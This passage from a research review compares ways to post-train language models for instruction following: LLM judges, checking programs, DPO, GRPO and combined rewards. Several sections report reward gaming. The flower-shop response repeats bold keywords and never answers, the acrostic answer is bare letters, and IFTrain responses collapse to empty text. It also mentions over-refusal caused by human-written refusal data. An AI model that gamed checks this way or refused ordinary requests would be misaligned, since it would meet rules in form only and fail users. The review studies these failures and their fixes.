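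Judges had more trouble with constraints on style or situation than with objective ones. They also did worse when instructions had more constraints or responses were better. Better responses contain fewer and subtler mistakes, so labels are least reliable for the high-quality pairs that developers often want. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) likewise found that judges' reliability varied with the type and number of constraints.

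*SEQUOR* (2026) reports the opposite weakness. Its four candidate judges were better at detecting violations than at confirming that a response met a constraint. But each test covered a single constraint, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview or GPT-5.2 had generated some of the reference answers to violate it. A deliberate violation is probably easier to notice than an accidental violation of one of five constraints.

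### Combining judges with programs

Programs handle exact requirements well and judges can assess meaning, so one solution is to divide the work between them. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) does this in a benchmark, using programs to check format, wording and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to check meaning and legal or business requirements. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human annotators on the requirements it checked was 0.82.

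The checklist study applies the idea to preference pairs. A language model turns each prompt into a list of yes/no requirements, weighted by importance. A judge scores every response from 0 to 100 on each requirement. If code can check a requirement, a program also gives a score of 0 or 100, and the method averages the two scores.

Suppose a notice must have exactly three exclamation marks, and the judge gives 70 to a correct notice and 90 to one that has a single mark. The program gives them 100 and 0, so the averages are 85 and 45. When a requirement has a working program, a response that passes can never score below one that fails on that requirement, however wrong the judge is. The failing response can still have a higher weighted total if it does better on other requirements.

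Unlike the labels from the same 72B judge without a checklist, these labels did not lower strict IFEval accuracy, and they led to an InFoBench score of 84.1 instead of 76.1. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the programs from that of the checklist, but it shows that detailed criteria can help when the judge scores responses one at a time and the criteria come from the user's own request. He and colleagues did not test this setup.

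*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses a stricter rule, choosing a response only if it passes the generated check for every constraint. If each of five checks wrongly fails a correct response 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, this rule rejects 23 percent of fully correct responses. Wrongly passing a response does more damage, because the chosen response may then violate a constraint.

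## Do the gains reach unfamiliar instructions, and does reinforcement learning do better?

A program can label preference pairs only for constraints that someone has written code to check, and many developers have done this for the 25 types in IFEval. The Tülu 3 preference data include more than 65,000 pairs with constraints from that list. Training on these pairs would raise a model's IFEval score even if the model learned only 25 separate habits, such as leaving out commas, and got no better at following new kinds of instructions.

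IFEval can also no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. Frontier models now get near-perfect scores on it, according to *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark with several constraints per request and several turns per conversation.

### A test with unfamiliar constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench to measure how well models follow constraints they have not trained on. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint, and none of the constraints come from IFEval. The researchers collected some constraints by asking users which ones they had tried with chatbots, and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question. The constraints are added to user requests from conversations that WildChat's developers had kept out of its public release, and people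 checked that each constraint suited its request.

In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 percent on IFBench. Both large and small models scored much lower on it than on IFEval. *STAIF* reports that GPT-4.1 fell from 87.8 percent on IFEval to 38.7 percent on IFBench, and Tülu 3 8B fell from 78.2 to 23.1 percent.

Those scores are now out of date. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 each. *InfiX-V1* (2026) gives scores from 59.9 to 73.7 for four recent models with public weights.

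Progress has been uneven. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, listed scores of 77 to 78 percent for recent Google models and 54 to 59 percent for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top in general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers put more effort into coding and tool use, and that this work rarely improves precise instruction-following. If so, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it follows unfamiliar constraints.

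### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The IFBench paper also compared DPO with GRPO, using the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. The DPO pairs came from its collection of responses by five models. In each pair, the chosen response met every constraint and the rejected one failed at least one. This requirement left 31,751 prompts with usable pairs.

They started each algorithm from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one trained with only SFT and the other with both SFT and DPO.

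| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT version | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT version, then DPO on constraints | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT version, then GRPO on constraints | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO version | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| DPO version, then DPO on constraints | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO version, then GRPO on constraints | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better in all four comparisons. It led by 8.9 and 10.0 points on the familiar constraints in IFEval, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench, or about ten and four prompts out of 300. This is strong evidence that GRPO teaches the trained constraints better, but weak evidence that it generalizes better.

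Further DPO training lowered the IFEval score of the version that had already gone through DPO from 81.1 to 79.7, while its IFBench score rose. The drop may come from a change in scoring. The starting scores look like loose accuracy, and the paper labels the new results "strict", which could refer to strict accuracy or to the set of pairs it calls by the same name. *STAIF* reports that the SFT version scores 2.4 points higher on loose accuracy than on strict, so a switch from loose to strict could account for the whole 1.4-point drop. The switch would not affect the comparison between the two algorithms.

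The researchers attribute DPO's weaker results to the scarcity of pairs for hard prompts, whereas GRPO needs no ready-made correct response. But the scarcity can't explain the gap in the table, because both algorithms trained only on prompts for which a correct response existed. It may help explain why the researchers' full GRPO recipe, which doesn't restrict its prompts this way, brought the same DPO version to 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench, though that recipe also differs in other ways, including its mix of constraints.

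Other properties of the pairs are more likely causes of the gap. All the responses were off-policy, and the model that wrote a response partly predicted its label. If all five models answered every prompt, their success rates imply that Qwen-72B wrote a third of the fully correct responses but only 18 percent of the failures, while Llama3-8b wrote 8 percent of the correct ones and 22 percent of the failures. The model being trained could therefore lower its loss a little by imitating Qwen-72B's style. A single mistake was also enough for a response to be rejected, so many rejected responses may have been only slightly worse than the chosen ones.

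GRPO also had far more text to learn from. It samples 16 responses per prompt, so one pass over the prompts produces about 508,000 responses, compared with 63,502 in the preference pairs.

The DPO runs used a β of 5. In plain DPO, this restricts the model very tightly, since a log-ratio difference of 0.6 over the whole response is enough for the sigmoid to reach 0.95. In the length-normalized form that the Tülu 3 developers used, the same β allows a difference of 0.6 per token, which is not restrictive. If the researchers used the plain form, a smaller β might have narrowed the gap.

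### Meeting the constraints and ignoring the task

The full GRPO recipe lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. The model's scores on knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning tests changed by at most 2.3 points.

In one training example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the required words over and over in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices, but a program that counts words and highlights would accept the response.

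To measure the effect more broadly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered its prompt with the constraint removed. The model scored lower after GRPO than before on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. Some decline is unavoidable because certain constraints conflict with a good answer, such as requiring each word of a summary to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. However, nothing in the flower shop prompt prevented the model from solving the problem.

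The researchers then added a second signal. A general reward model gives each response a quality score $S$, and the final reward $F$ depends on this score and the constraint reward $V$:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They set the threshold α to 7, roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose each constraint in the library prompt is worth one point.

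| Response | Constraints met | Quality score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good notice | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| A good notice with one mistake | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Filler that meets every constraint | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A good notice with two mistakes | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| A good notice that meets no constraint | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A response that crosses the quality threshold gains 1.5 points, which is more than it gets for meeting one constraint but less than for meeting two. Filler now scores lower than a good notice with one mistake, but still higher than a good notice with two mistakes.

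| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO with the constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO with the combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but the model kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The researchers describe the new instruction-following scores as slightly lower, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of almost 15 points on IFBench. Less training may explain part of the drop, since the combined run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, while their usual setup averages 2,000 steps with 16 responses.

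### Checking the content as well

A general quality score does not distinguish a response that ignores the request from one that is merely dull. A more specific approach is to have a language model check whether the response meets some of the requirements.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, divided constraints into hard ones (length, format and keywords), which code checks, and soft ones such as style and content, which the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks. Each check gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints of that kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average. The researchers first tested the idea on pairs of responses, where the better one had to score higher. Code alone was right 48.6 percent of the time, QwQ alone 37.4 percent, and the two together 58.1 percent. (That test is also called IFBench but has no connection with the benchmark above.)

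To create 22,000 prompts, a language model read existing responses and wrote constraints that they already met, which keeps impossible combinations of constraints rare. Training the Tülu 3 SFT model on these prompts with GRPO raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. The finished Tülu 3 model, which had trained on about 271,000 preference pairs, had a lower strict IFEval score of 79.7.

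The two models ended at almost the same level on AlpacaEval, although this one rose and the one in the previous experiment fell. The earlier model started from the DPO version, which scored 33.5, and dropped to 21.3. This one started from the SFT version, which left much more room to improve. The finished Tülu 3 model scored 39.9 in the tests by Peng and colleagues, so the preference pairs still gave much better results on open-ended requests.

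The training helped with system prompts and longer conversations, although the training data contained only single requests in English. On SysBench, a test of following system prompts, the score rose from 33.2 to 54.7. But the training made almost no difference on unfamiliar verifiable constraints. *STAIF* reports that the trained model scored 23.5 on IFBench, compared with 22.1 for the SFT version. The hard constraints in the training data covered only three broad kinds, which may be too few for the skill to generalize.

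*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) went further and based most of the reward on content. Each prompt specifies an outline for a document and separate constraints for each section. One section might have to be in German, use "tournament" at least three times and explain how a championship began. The outline counts for 10 percent of the score and everything else for 90 percent. A language model judges the content requirements, so a document that satisfies only the formatting rules receives very little reward.

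They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on these prompts and, separately, on IFTrain, the public training set that accompanies IFBench. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench contain human-written requests with requirements on both content and form.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
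| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, even though the two share no constraints, but it lowered the scores on both sets of human-written requests. A model can therefore learn to follow new constraints of a familiar style without getting better at what people usually ask for. Since anyone can now train on IFTrain, rising IFBench scores may partly reflect this narrower skill.

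During training on IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. Some late responses were empty headings or a repeated phrase. Training on LIFT-Train did not cause this collapse, even in a version without outlines, whose prompts look much more like IFTrain's. This supports the view that the content requirements prevented the collapse, although the topics also differed.

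LIFT-Train prevented the damage, but its gains were mostly limited to its own benchmark, where the score rose by 39.9 points. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by about one point or less.

### What developers found in practice

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that serves more than 200 applications inside the technology company T-Tech. The researchers reviewed 2,500 responses with errors and found that 37.9 percent had failed mainly by breaking a formatting rule or another instruction. They therefore built about 26,000 Russian prompts with constraints, along with programs to check whether responses satisfied them.

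DPO on these data did not help. An 8-billion-parameter model met 76.5 percent of the constraints on a Russian version of IFEval after SFT and 75.0 percent after DPO, while its average response became about 1.5 times as long. One possible reason is that SFT had already trained the model on correct responses to such prompts. The longer responses may also have broken some limits.

When only the checking programs supplied the reward, GRPO raised compliance quickly, but the model then began to give nearly empty answers. In one case, the system prompt required an acrostic, a text in which the first letters of the lines spell a given word, and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies. The model wrote only the seven letters of the word, one per line.

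The team adopted the combined reward but replaced its fixed threshold, α, with the average quality score of eight responses from a much larger Qwen model to the same prompt. Some requests naturally lead to lower scores, and a fixed threshold would penalize even good responses to them. The share of constraints met rose to 80.2 percent, the best result among the rewards they compared. However, the original Qwen3-8B had scored 78.6 percent before any of this training, so part of the gain only made up for what SFT had lost.

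For the final 32-billion-parameter system, Tsymboi and colleagues trained separate models for constraints, tool use and general quality, then merged their parameters. The constraint model scored 82.7 on the Russian IFEval, up from 78.7 for the shared SFT model, but lost 1.7 points on a test built from the company's own requests. The merged model scored 79.9 on IFEval, so they gave up most of the gain in compliance to keep the other abilities.

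*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about preference pairs. For the 1.9-billion-parameter chat model, people built and labeled pairs of responses in which one meets a constraint and the other doesn't, and the developers cite length control as a success. But the instruction-following score rose only slightly, from 2.143 to 2.178 out of 3, on an in-house test with a little over 300 prompts in five categories. If the categories are equal in size, about 60 prompts test instruction following, and the gain is about two points in total across them. The dataset also included pairs for writing and safety, so the constraint pairs may not account for all of the gain.

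Their safety data provide more evidence on how the source of responses affects the model. Training with human-written refusals as the chosen responses made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. Refusals that the model wrote in response to a special system prompt did not have these effects.

### Preference pairs first, reinforcement learning second

*STAIF* uses preference data for soft constraints and then GRPO for hard ones. Each prompt in the first stage has one chosen response and three rejected ones. To produce the rejected responses, a model answers altered prompts with half of the soft constraints missing, all of them missing, or all of them reversed. Writing $\hat r$ for β times the log-ratio, the loss is

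$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{\hat r(x,y_i^-)}}\right].$$

With a single rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The second stage rewards the model for the share of hard constraints its own responses meet.

The researchers compared this order with simpler alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the strict check per prompt.

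| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| GRPO on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then GRPO, both on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| Preference stage on soft constraints, then GRPO on hard ones | 87.0 | 44.2 |

GRPO again beats DPO, here by 2.5 points on IFEval and 4.4 on IFBench. Its lead is much smaller on familiar constraints than in the Tülu comparison and larger on unfamiliar ones, so its size depends on the data.

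Separating soft from hard constraints may contribute less than it appears to in the table. The staged method scored 85.0 and 42.2 with one rejected response per prompt instead of three. If the ordinary DPO runs also used one rejected response per prompt, the separation itself added 0.5 and 1.1 points. Every result comes from a single run.

The preference stage still improved both scores. Starting from the Tülu 3 SFT version, the complete method scored 90.4 on IFEval and 50.3 on IFBench, compared with 85.1 and 42.2 without the preference stage. The IFBench gain is surprising because programs check every constraint in IFBench, whereas the preference pairs contrasted soft constraints. The chosen responses also met the hard constraints and came from much stronger models, so the model may have learned things from them beyond the intended contrast.

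### Which attributes still matter?

In GRPO there are no chosen and rejected responses. Each response receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. If μ is the average reward of all the responses to the prompt and *s* is the standard deviation of those rewards, a response with reward *r* has the advantage

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{s}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation often makes the size of the margin irrelevant. If half of the responses to the library prompt meet three constraints and half meet two, the advantages are +1 and −1. They are the same if half meet all four constraints and half meet none. The rewards do have to differ, since equal rewards make every advantage zero.

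With GRPO, absolute quality no longer needs a cutoff either. A response that meets two of four constraints can have a positive advantage early in training and a negative one later, when most responses meet three. But GRPO can only reinforce responses the model already sometimes writes. Peng and colleagues measured how much room for improvement this leaves by sampling 64 responses per IFEval prompt. The chance that at least one was fully correct was over 20 percentage points higher than the chance that a single response was.

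The source of the responses no longer varies, because the model being trained writes all of them, so another model's habits cannot reveal the label. Shared text also matters little, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all the responses begin with the same sentence, that sentence's contributions to the gradient cancel, provided the loss does not weight tokens by response length.

Difficulty still matters in reinforcement learning, but it depends on both the prompt and the current model. If only fully correct responses earn a reward and the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, all 16 responses fail on 85 percent of attempts and the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit reduces this problem. When only one of the 16 responses is correct, it counts heavily, with an advantage of 3.9 compared with −0.26 for each failure. The weak IFBench result for the three kinds of hard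 constraint suggests that the variety of constraints also still matters.

The source of the labels matters more in GRPO than in DPO. In DPO, the checking program's errors affect training only if responses in the fixed dataset trigger them. A response of seven bare letters would rarely appear in such a dataset, so it wouldn't matter that the program accepts it. In GRPO, once the model writes such a response and gets a high reward, training makes similar responses more common until they dominate.

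An LLM judge adds its own errors to the reward, and even the best judge in *IF-RewardBench* ranked responses less accurately than people did. In *ComplexIF*, replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of models stable. How much such a shift affects training depends on how the reward uses the judge's scores. If one judge scores every response to a prompt lower by the same amount, the subtraction in the advantage removes the difference. But if the reward uses a fixed threshold, a stricter judge could push most good responses below it.

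The attributes of preference pairs can still affect the final result by shaping the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Tülu 3 scored higher when GRPO started from the DPO version than from the SFT version, and the preference stage in *STAIF* added eight points on IFBench. None of these experiments varied the margin, source or difficulty of the pairs while keeping the reinforcement learning the same, so it is unknown whether the differences those attributes make under DPO would remain after reinforcement learning.
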